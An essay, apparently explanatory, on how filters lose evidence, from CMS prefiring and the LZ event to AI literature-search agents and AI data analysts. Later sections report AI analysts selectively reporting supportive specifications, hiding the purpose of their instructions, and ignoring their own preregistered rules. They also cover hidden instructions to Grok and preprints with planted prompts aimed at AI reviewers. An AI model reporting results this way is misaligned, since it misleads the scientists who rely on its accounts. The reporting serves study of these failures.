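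With each recorded event, CMS stores Level-1's results and decisions for the two crossings before it and the two after. An analyst can therefore count the unprefirable events in which the rules blocked a "yes" for crossing −1. CMS would normally have lost these events. If 100 out of 1,000 unprefirable events had a blocked "yes", the prefiring probability for that kind of event is about 10%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

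Only about 0.1% of events are unprefirable, so the method needs a lot of data. Getting those 1,000 events takes a sample of about a million. An analysis with 5,000 events will have about five unprefirable ones, far too few to measure a loss of 10%. It has to use a correction from a larger sample of similar events.

CMS was also lucky to have the unprefirable events, which were an accidental by-product of buffer rules its engineers wrote to protect the readout. The stored decisions were just as important, because without them analysts would have had a set of undamaged events but no direct way to tell which ones the fault would have removed.

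### How much was lost

The size of the loss depended on what physicists were looking for. One of the worst-affected analyses was a search for Higgs bosons that decay into invisible particles, possibly dark matter. CMS looked for Higgs bosons made by vector boson fusion, which also sends out two energetic jets, often close to the beam line and so towards the most damaged crystals. The correction for prefiring was about 1% when the two jets had a combined mass of 200 GeV and rose to as much as 20% above 3,500 GeV.

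The pass probability was lowest at high combined jet mass, where a signal was most likely to appear, because physicists use a large mass to distinguish this process from background. A uniform loss of 20% would have been much easier to handle. Without the correction, a real excess of 10% or 15% at high mass could have looked like a slight deficit. The two affected years also supplied more than half of the good-quality data that CMS recorded between 2016 and 2018, although the fault was milder at the start.

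In early 2018, CMS reset the timing of the electronics in the affected part of the calorimeter, which protected later data. For the earlier data, the corrections can restore the right totals on average, but nobody can examine the individual events that prefiring removed.

### Filters that kept what they set aside

A popular story about the ozone hole seems to describe a similar loss. In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported from ground measurements that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone there since 1978, but according to the story, NASA missed the hole because its software had automatically thrown away the low readings as errors.

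NASA scientists who worked on the data remember it differently. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (the usual measure of the ozone overhead) because nobody expected values that low, but it kept them. In 1984 the team noticed a growing number of flags over Antarctica. A ground station at the South Pole was reporting about 300 units, which gave them reason to doubt the satellite, but the station's figures later turned out to be wrong. The flag delayed NASA, and the station's error probably delayed it more. The British team published first, but NASA could still use the stored readings to map the hole in earlier years.

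In a recent case, physicists at the dark matter experiment LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) set aside a whole range of energies. LZ monitors 10 tonnes of liquid xenon, nearly a mile underground in South Dakota, for the recoil of a nucleus struck by a WIMP, a hypothetical heavy particle that could make up dark matter. On 1 September 2026 the collaboration announced a single event, with a recoil energy of about 248 keV, that it has great difficulty explaining with known backgrounds. According to *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (Fernandez, 2026), the event is named LZ.230616 because it occurred on 16 June 2023, so it had been in LZ's data for more than three years before the announcement.

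LZ had already searched the same 220 days of data, but only for the simplest kinds of WIMP interaction, in which a WIMP bounces off a nucleus and usually gives it little energy. Harder impacts are rarer still because the parts of the nucleus stop responding in unison, as *A possible interpretation of the LUX-ZEPLIN recoil event in the 2HD+a scenario* (2026) explains. Almost all the expected signal was at low energy, so it was reasonable for that search to leave out higher energies. JiJi Fan, a theorist quoted in Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), pointed out that the simplest interaction can't explain the new event, since it would also have produced many weaker recoils.

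*First Constraints on WIMP-Nucleon Effective Field Theory Couplings* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2023) had already extended the energy range to about 270 keV for LZ's first 60 days of data and found no significant excess. The 2026 analysis did the same for the later batch. Widening the search took months of extra work on possible backgrounds, but LZ didn't have to run the detector again.

The event has not been shown to be dark matter. *ALP-mediated inelastic dark matter and the LUX-ZEPLIN high-recoil candidate event LZ230616* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its significance as 3.4 sigma for the best-fitting type of interaction, and 2.6 sigma after allowing for the number of types that LZ tried. That is well short of the 5 sigma that physicists require for a discovery, since at 2.6 sigma known backgrounds alone would produce something this striking in about one search out of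 200. *Exothermic dark matter and the 248 keV nuclear recoil in LUX-ZEPLIN* (2026) adds that the analysis was not blind, meaning LZ had not hidden the relevant data from its analysts while they settled on a method.

Outsiders have also been able to question the background estimate. LZ expected only 0.0106 background events in the part of the data where this event appeared. Some of that background comes from radioactivity that strikes an electron in the xenon and, very rarely, looks like a nuclear recoil. *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP, 2026) uses LZ's published simulation settings to calculate the odds of this as roughly one in ten million per decay at the event's energy. It also constructs other response curves that match LZ's to within about 1% for typical decays but can change the odds of such an extreme case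 by a factor of more than 100,000. The paper argues only that the published calibration doesn't rule out these other curves, not that LZ's curve is wrong.

That dispute can be settled. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues list measurements that would determine the odds, and LZ is still analyzing about twice as much data as the set that contained the event.

### The same fault in an AI assistant

AI assistants can lose evidence through a similar chain of steps. Suppose an assistant collects clinical trials for a review and keeps only one document per trial to avoid counting any trial twice. It mistakes a conference abstract for the full report of a trial, so when the real report turns up, the assistant rejects it as a duplicate. A later step drops the abstract because it contains no usable data. The trial has disappeared from the review, although the only mistake was misidentifying the abstract. If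 trials with disappointing results are more likely to have an early abstract and a late report, the review will also be biased towards the treatment.

Even careful checking of the included trials would not uncover this. An equivalent of tag-and-probe would also fail. A reviewer could have two models screen the documents separately, then use the overlap between their selections to estimate how many good trials both had missed. This works if the models make independent mistakes on documents that both of them see. If the duplicate rule runs first, neither model sees the reports it removes, so the estimate can look excellent even though those trials are missing.

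CMS found its loss using only recorded events. The unprefirable events were informative because the fault could not remove them. A check on kept items can work if some of them were protected from the faulty step and there is a record of what that step would have done to them.

CMS had to rely on chance for such events, but the designers of an AI assistant can create them. They could switch off the duplicate rule for a random 1% of trials, keep every document found for those trials, and log which ones the rule would have rejected. Someone could read the logged documents and count the full reports among them. This would take little extra work, since the assistant has already found the documents. It would measure only the losses from that rule. An earlier mistake, such as a search that never reached a particular registry, would need a separate test.

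## How an AI literature search can mislead with true sources

Even without a fault like the duplicate rule, an AI assistant can mislead its user by passing on an uneven selection of sound studies. People did this long before AI. In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised the research most favourable to smoking. The industry's strategy included promoting independent studies that happened to suit it.

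### A propagandist who tells no lies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models that strategy mathematically. In one reading of the model, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that B is either a little better or a little worse than A. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it on a number of patients and shares the result with colleagues, and all the scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers start out sceptical of B and run no trials. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result and forwards only the ones in which B did badly.

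In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Some arithmetic shows why. Under Bayes' rule, a trial of B changes a policymaker's odds that B is better as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^(successes − failures)

The weight of a trial is therefore its successes minus its failures. With 10 patients, the average trial has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so its weight is +1. But about 26% of trials will have fewer than five successes by chance, and their average weight is about −3. If 20 scientists test B, the propagandist has about five such trials to forward in each round, with a total weight of about −16. A policymaker would have to hear directly from 16 of the 20 scientists to offset them. One who hears from ten will drift towards the wrong answer, although every trial was real and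 honestly reported.

Under this count, the policymaker treats a trial as new evidence when the propagandist repeats it. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the model without double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar. In the example above, removing double counting would lower the break-even point to about nine scientists.

Larger trials give a propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 100 patients per trial, about 13% of trials favor the worse treatment, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand do. Misleading results are also rarer when the difference between the treatments is bigger. Adding scientists may not help, because if policymakers keep listening to the same number of them, a larger field often produces more misleading trials to choose from. Selective sharing works best when effects are small and there are many small studies,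 as in much of biomedicine.

Selecting only some of the true sources is less likely to mislead readers when large studies agree. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* describes asking Elicit, an AI review tool, whether vaccines cause autism. The tool reported that studies consistently found no association, and rephrasing the question several times didn't change the answer. On such a question, there would hardly be enough contrary studies for even a badly skewed filter to mislead readers.

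Filtering can also mislead when nobody intends it to. In another version of the model, a "fair" journalist replaces the propagandist and reports one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly. In the example above, one result from each side would add about +0.5 on average, while two trials picked at random would add +2 and all 20 trials +20. An AI assistant instructed to present both sides of every question could slow its users' learning in the same way.

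### What a reader can infer from silence

The policymakers in this model are rather naive, because they never ask what the propagandist has left out. Economists have also studied readers who do ask. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the reasoning with student grades. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will guess that the other students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their average too. The remaining students then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by revealing their average.

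Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very bad, the salesman can do no better than disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a case fairly close to a research report of limited length, in which the buyer has time for only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts. The salesman shows the best *k*, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

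But Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In effect, as Milgrom points out, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers manage to keep bad news to themselves. One answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news. Suppose that a proportion *p* of students have no grades to show and can't prove it. As Smith sets out the model, students then stay silent below a threshold *T*, which equals the average that an employer should expect from a silent student:

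*T* = [*p*μ + (1 − *p*) *F*(*T*) *m*(*T*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*) *F*(*T*)]

Here μ is the average for all students, *F*(*T*) is the share of grades below *T*, and *m*(*T*) is the average of those grades. If one student in five has no grades, *T* is about 2.62. Nearly a third of the students with grades can hide them, and the employer will assume each of them has a 2.62.

Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, give an example closer to science, in which a seller tests a product and the test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result says nothing and looks the same as a seller whose test was inconclusive. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states more generally that unravelling fails when the reader is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove a lack of evidence.

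A scientist reading an AI report is in Dye's situation. If the report cites 15 studies, the scientist can't tell whether the assistant found 15 or 60. If it cites no opposing studies, there may be none, the search may have missed them, or the assistant may have found them and left them out. A log of everything retrieved would bring the scientist closer to Milgrom's case, but it wouldn't cover papers the search missed.

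In one way the scientist is worse off than Dye's investors, who know that managers want a high share price and that any information they withhold is therefore probably unfavorable. A scientist usually doesn't know which way an assistant is biased, or whether it is biased at all, and so can't correct for it even on average.

Real readers also tend to be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. People who use an AI report rarely get feedback about what it omitted.

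### Four places to lose a study

A deep research agent works in a loop. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that writes a query and receives up to ten results, each with a title, some content and a web address. The agent compares the results with the user's request, then either selects some or writes another query. Studies can drop out when the agent writes a query, when the results are ranked, when the agent chooses documents, or when it decides to stop.

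A query about a drug's benefits tends to match papers that report benefits. The New Republic reports that small changes in wording can dramatically alter the output of AI review tools, and that the same question can bring up different studies on different days. A tool also searches only the databases it can access, and many tools rely on freely available papers. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M's medical library, told the magazine that AI "gives you false sense that everything has been searched".

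The search engine then selects the ten results the agent sees. If it favours heavily cited papers, a recent failure to replicate a famous finding will probably rank below the original. An item's place in the list can also affect whether a model picks it. Song and colleagues therefore rotated each list so that their agents saw every item once in every position.

An agent choosing documents may know little more than what their abstracts say. In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots the title and address of a paper and asked for a few specific items, including the last sentence of the introduction. The chatbots failed on at least one item in more than 70% of cases, and they often returned text from the abstract instead. A system that reads this way could easily miss a disappointing result that appears only in the body of a paper.

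The rule for when an agent stops searching can bias the evidence it collects, even if nothing else does. An agent might read documents in random order, each equally likely to support or oppose a claim, and stop once supporting documents lead by two, or after ten documents if that never happens. It would finish with a supporting majority in 55% of runs and an opposing majority in only 32%. The bias arises because the agent stops when the evidence is favourable and otherwise keeps looking, even though it has no preference for any document.

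### How many papers agents miss

In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared deep research agents with experts who had already surveyed a field. They took 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, whose classification schemes cite 3,815 papers in total, about 53 per survey. They gave seven agents the topic of each survey and counted how many of the same papers each agent found. Recall is the share of the papers cited by the experts that an agent found, and precision is the share of the agent's papers that the experts had cited.

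| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Doubao | 3.2% | 3.8% |

In a retest with three newer agents, the best recall rose only to 25.1%. The gain came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered the agents' precision. In 119 of the 504 original runs, the agent had retrieved the survey used as the answer key, and the survey's reference list would have supplied the missing papers.

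These figures don't mean that agents miss four-fifths of the relevant literature, because each survey reflects one team's choices and another team of experts would surely have cited some different papers. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much two such teams would agree. All 72 surveys are about language models, a field with an enormous number of papers. But the reference lists can't explain why one agent found nearly seven times as many of the cited papers as another.

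Wu and colleagues asked narrower questions, such as which papers on a given topic had appeared on one preprint server in a given month, and compared the responses with lists of answers that experts had validated. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used through their ordinary web interfaces, missed more than 60% of the relevant papers. Differences of taste among experts are a less likely explanation here, because the questions had fairly definite answers. The models tested are now out of date.

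### Recall in abstract screening

Systematic reviews provide a cleaner test because the candidate papers are fixed in advance. Reviewers collect thousands of abstracts and decide which papers to read in full, and researchers can then compare a language model's choices with theirs. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a benchmark in which 18 models screened abstracts for three biomedical reviews. The models missed between 14% and 100% of the relevant papers, and more than half in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review.

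Results are usually reported as accuracy, which had partly hidden how many relevant papers the models lost. In one of the reviews, only 172 of about 4,500 abstracts were relevant, so a model could reject everything and still be right 96% of the time, as one model did. Another was right only 92% of the time but found 82 of the 172 papers, which makes it much more useful. In a software engineering review with 9,695 articles, the most accurate model lost 63.3% of the relevant ones. Madeyski and colleagues propose a score that treats losing a relevant paper as ten times as bad as keeping an irrelevant one. The model that did best on that score lost only 5.8% of the relevant articles.

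More careful designs do better. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on abstracts from their own review. Explicit criteria for including and excluding papers improved the average screening score by 28.8%. Combining the votes of several models then gave perfect recall on the test set and cut human reviewers' work by about 90%.

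That perfect score rests on very few papers. Zabaleta and Lin first labelled 2,000 abstracts by hand and found only 52 relevant ones, and the test set was only part of that sample. When they ran the same combination of models on the other 40,981 abstracts, it rejected 36,816. They checked 500 of those rejects and found two relevant papers. At that rate, the models would have missed about 147 relevant papers. The models found 1,767, so recall would be about 92%. With only two misses in the sample, recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 99%.

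A model's performance on one review only weakly predicts its performance on the next. In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for systematic reviews published a joint statement on AI. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, who co-wrote the statement, told The New Republic that reviewers need to validate a tool within the specific review before using it.

### Preference for certain sources

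Low recall alone doesn't show that an agent favours some papers over others. Song and colleagues tested 12 models for favouritism, using 2,536 requests for scholarly papers as well as requests for products and hotels. A separate language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The team then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

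All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others. In scholarly search, the models chose papers from the most common source 16 to 34 percentage points more often than papers from an average source, and papers from another common source 5 to 26 points less often.

These preferences sometimes outweighed the request. Song and colleagues examined pairs of results where one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent picked only one. Across the three kinds of search, agents typically picked the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better one came from a disfavoured source. When the sources were reversed, they picked the worse result about 2% of the time.

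In a further test, the team swapped the displayed sources of two results but left the titles and content unchanged. The same scholarly paper was 9 to 21 points more likely to be chosen under a preferred source's name, depending on the model. The source's name therefore affects the choice even when the content is the same.

Some of this preference may be reasonable. A scientist also gives weight to where a paper appeared, since one website may carry peer-reviewed work and another may not. The judge had only titles and snippets, so it couldn't tell whether two papers that met the same requirements were equally sound. It is harder to justify passing over the better match for the request in two-thirds of such cases.

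### Whether the missing studies lean one way

As with any filter, random losses make an agent's answer less precise but don't slant it. Suppose that a meta-analysis averages the effects found by equally informative studies. If *r* is the agent's recall, the error from using only the studies it found is

average of found − average of all = (1 − *r*) × (average of found − average of missed)

If a search had a recall of 21% and missed studies at random, the standard error would roughly double, and a correct calculation would show this. But suppose the studies it found had an average effect of 0.40 and the ones it missed had an average of 0.30. The pooled effect would then be too high by about 0.08. At 95% recall, the same difference would shift it by only 0.005, so high recall limits the bias even when the filter favors studies with larger effects.

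TaxoBench, PaperAsk and the screening benchmarks count the papers a search misses, but neither they nor the tests of source preference check whether the missed papers' findings differ from those of the papers found. A difference is plausible because journals strongly prefer positive results to null ones. If an agent favours prominent journals over the repositories and trial registries where null results are more likely to appear, it will overstate effects. Someone could test this by giving an agent questions that meta-analyses have already answered, pooling only the studies it finds, and comparing the result with the published estimate.

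Papers missed at random can still matter a great deal when the reader isn't averaging results. A single report of a rare, serious side effect may be the most important paper on a drug, and an agent with a recall of 21% will probably miss it.

### Accident, training and intent

Agents lose studies by accident. Wu and colleagues gave models the addresses of three papers and asked whether each supported a given claim. The models failed 12% to 18% of the time through their web interfaces, but only 1% to 3% of the time when they received the full text directly. The web versions tended to fetch far more sources than the user had asked for, and the extra material led to errors. These failures came from the search machinery, not from any opinion about the papers. Accidental gaps can still be one-sided. For example, a tool that can't get past paywalls will lean towards the findings of freely available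 papers.

There is also good experimental evidence that training can create a preference. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shopping sites and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. When one site's name accompanied the better product in 80% of 5,000 training examples, the models later chose that site 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. At 20%, they chose it about a quarter of the time, and at 50% they showed no preference. The training rewarded only choosing the better product, but the models learned to use the site's name as a shortcut.

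The experiment shows how such a preference can arise, though it doesn't prove that commercial models acquired theirs this way. Training on balanced examples may be a remedy, since it almost removed the models' existing preference for Amazon. But simply telling five models that a product's website had no relation to its price barely changed their choices.

Deliberate steering could come from a developer, an outsider or the model itself. A developer could do it most easily, since the same training method would work just as well if used deliberately, and written instructions can be enough if they name what to avoid. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, found that it had hidden instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company removed the line and said that an employee had added it without approval.

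Outsiders can plant text for a model to read. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give a favourable review, some in white text on a white background. The instructions targeted peer review, but a research agent reads the same files. The retrieval benchmarks don't measure how often such text changes what an agent retrieves or cites.

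These measurements record what an agent chose but not why, so they provide no evidence for or against a model steering a search towards ends of its own. A consistent lean towards one publisher would look the same in Song and colleagues' data whether it came from a training shortcut or from somebody's intention. The cause still matters for an audit, because an accidental gap or a learned preference will probably appear in any large enough test, while someone who steers the search deliberately can limit the steering to a few topics.

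### Human searchers miss studies too

Agents would look less bad if they were compared with real human reviewers, who also miss relevant studies. In a 2020 randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, one person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, and two people screening the same abstracts missed 3%. The estimated loss of about 8% in Zabaleta and Lin's review falls between the two, though the estimate is rough and the tasks were different. But most of the models Madeyski and colleagues examined did far worse than a single person.

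Screening benchmarks also overstate how accurate human reviewers are, because they treat human decisions as the right answers. If the reviewers overlooked a relevant paper, any model that selects it is marked wrong.

Human reviewers have preferences too. Weatherall and colleagues point out that people who write literature reviews, and university teachers choosing course material, can hardly avoid being guided by their own beliefs. They may act as unwitting propagandists, much like the fair journalist.

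But people differ from one another more than AI models seem to. Reviewers who trained in different places and read different journals will miss and favour different studies, so some of their errors cancel out across a field. Song and colleagues found that the 12 models largely agreed about sources. Most models clearly favoured or avoided 32 of the most common sources in the three kinds of search, and every model leaned the same way on 27 of those. If two assistants leave out the same papers, two scientists who each put a question to a different one may mistake the matching answers for confirmation.

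## How AI analysts choose which results and hypotheses to report

A literature search determines which evidence an AI assistant can use. If the assistant then analyses data, it filters again, because it can usually analyse the same data in many reasonable ways but will report only one or a few of the results. Assistants that propose hypotheses filter even more heavily, since most of their ideas are never tested in a laboratory.

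### One dataset, thousands of analyses

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, covering the measures, the sample, the control variables and the statistical model. An analyst with three defensible options at each of seven steps has 3⁷ = 2,187 specifications to choose from, and competent people choose differently. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 project in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't.

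This freedom inflates false findings when analysts choose a specification after seeing the results. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Suppose that there is no real effect and an analyst runs 20 independent tests. The chance that at least one of them comes out significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Suppose an AI analyst tests 20 independent specifications at the 5% level when there is no real effect. The chance that at least one is significant is 64%, but if the analyst reports only that one, readers will think a false positive had a one-in-20 chance. The 64% is a rough upper limit, because real specifications use mostly the same people and similar measures, so their results tend to be correlated. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.9, the chance would be about 15%, which is still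 three times the 5% that readers assume. An AI agent can easily run far more than 20 specifications, which would raise the chance further.

An analyst can bias which results get reported without cheating. After a disappointing result, the analyst may look for a flaw, find a real one and fix it, but might not have looked for flaws if the result had been welcome. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". The search agent that stops reading once the evidence is favourable introduces bias in much the same way.

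### Agents with opposite beliefs

People rarely record the analyses they try and abandon, but software can log every analysis an AI agent runs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used such logs to study how agents choose what to report. They gave agents data on four disputed questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare spending, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether body weight depends on the balance between two groups of gut bacteria.

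Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief about the question, taken from a real position in the literature, and a request to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody told the agents to look for a particular result. Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten specifications and looking at the results in each round. It then picked one of its 100 specifications as its finding. The experiment assigned 20 agents to each of two opposing beliefs on each question, producing 160 reports.

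On all four questions, the reports leaned towards the agents' assigned beliefs. On immigration, the agents estimated how much each extra percentage point of immigrants changes support for welfare, and those with opposing beliefs differed by an average of 2 percentage points. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real relationship. The agents still differed by 0.8 points, so their choices alone can create disagreement even when the data contain no real relationship.

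In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a specification to report. For example, measuring immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country usually gave negative effects on support for welfare, while measuring it by the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used the second measure more often. When two agents saw almost the same slightly negative estimate in an early round, the anti-immigration agent recorded it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and controlled for them.

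Review caught so little because both of those responses are defensible. A second AI system, from a different company, checked the 160 reports for errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy and passed 137. Miao and colleagues also had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics review each of 40 reports, and 31 of those reports passed by majority vote. The human reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, so their result is uncertain, but the AI reviewer passed reports from both sides at similar rates.

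The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen specification, as a reader of a published paper would. The bias was in how that specification compared with the other 99, so even a careful reading of the summary would not have exposed it. To find it, an auditor would need the log of the whole search.

### Agents told what to find

Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor much more information, letting it read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. Their experiment used the referee data, a trial of AI coding tools and a long-running survey of American voters. They fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate, then tried five sets of instructions on four language models in 4,946 runs.

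One set of instructions was neutral. A second told the agent to expect the hypothesis to be false, and a third told it to expect the hypothesis to be true. The last two told it to search exhaustively for the specification that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these also told it not to mention the purpose of the exercise in its report. Agents given the strongest instructions concluded that the data supported the hypothesis more often than agents told to expect a false one, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the coding trial. The difference between agents told only to expect a true hypothesis and those told to expect a false one was modest.

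The auditor rejected 53% to 57% of the runs by agents told to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of other runs. It found that the confirmation-seeking agents searched through specifications and overstated their findings far more often. Access to the transcript therefore helps, but more than four in ten of the confirmation-seeking runs still passed, and the gap in conclusions narrowed but didn't close. Reading the prompts would have exposed the steering at once, and Bertran and colleagues argue that scientists should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

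In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found that an instruction can change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. They asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using the same survey programme as Miao and colleagues. Each run produced a plan, a set of fitted models and a written verdict. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

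| Agent | No added instruction | Told that it believes the hypothesis | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When told to select supporting results, Claude Code gave 18 supportive verdicts, up from 2. But the share of its models showing a significant negative effect rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

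The plans help explain the change. Without the instruction, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. None of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. With the instruction, only eight plans contained such a rule, and Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the lack of a rule in the other 12.

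The lack of a rule can't explain all the supportive verdicts. Of the 20 runs, 18 reached one and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have supported the hypothesis. A few had rules loose enough to allow this. More often, Claude Code seems to have written a rule and then ignored it, since only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. Writing down a rule in advance does little unless a person or a simple program applies it to the estimates afterwards.

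Codex's results hardly changed when it was given the same data and instruction, and the experiment covers only one question in social science, so the findings may not generalise.

The three experiments also gave different results on whether a belief alone is enough to bias an agent. It was in Miao and colleagues' experiment, but it had little effect in the other two. This may be because Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs and had each agent look at results and try again over ten rounds, which gave a slight preference many chances to affect the outcome. Alizadeh and colleagues compared believers with neutral agents and averaged over all the models in a run, so their estimates would not show whether an agent favoured one model at the end. The agents also ran on different language models. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so we can't safely assume that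 a scientist's casual remark about an expected result is harmless.

### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

An agent that chooses among hypotheses is guessing which experiments would succeed, whereas one that chooses among analyses has already run them. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) points out that an agent's early choices determine which experiments it runs later, so this guessing can happen even when nobody asks the agent to rank anything.

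Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini models, ranks hypotheses openly. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist states a goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a certain cancer. One agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses. Another reviews them, starting with a quick check that discards any that look flawed or unoriginal. The quick check doesn't use web search, so, like the Level-1 trigger, it makes seemingly irreversible decisions from limited information. Hypotheses that pass get a fuller review with a literature search.

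The survivors enter a tournament, in which a ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one. Ratings follow the Elo system from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points by winning and loses them by losing. In the usual version of Elo, a hypothesis with a lead of *d* points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time.

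Co-Scientist saves computing time by concentrating on hypotheses that already rank highly. Top-ranked hypotheses are compared in a simulated debate over several turns, while lower-ranked ones get a single-turn comparison. Co-Scientist also prioritizes new and highly ranked hypotheses for further matches, and another agent keeps refining the top-ranked ones and combining their best features. Low-ranked hypotheses therefore have fewer chances to recover from an unlucky start. A hypothesis with a 60% chance of winning each match will lose its first two 16% of the time. At the end, Co-Scientist writes its research overview from the top-ranked hypotheses.

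Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin emphasise that a scientist will always be in the loop. But a scientist who reads the overview gets involved only after the system has done most of the discarding.

### Whether highly ranked ideas succeed

The laboratory results are encouraging, with six successes in 11 tests. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists chose five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drug candidates to test on cancer cells, and three inhibited the cells. In a second round, limited to drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, experts picked three and one worked. For liver fibrosis, or scarring, experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses about types of drug, and *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types reduced scarring in laboratory tissue.

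Six out of 11 is a good rate for early drug ideas, but it doesn't show that the ranking works, because experts chose all 11 from the top of the list. If they had picked 11 from the bottom and six of those had also worked, the tournament would have added nothing.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) compares Co-Scientist's choice of drugs for liver fibrosis with a human expert's. Co-Scientist chose three drugs, and two worked. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two, and neither worked. This is weak evidence, because if two of the five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time by chance.

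José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, provided a better test of the ranking. His team had worked out how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria but hadn't yet published the answer. Given the problem, Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched the team's. A random ordering would have put it first one time in five, so the result is impressive mainly because the list included the right answer.

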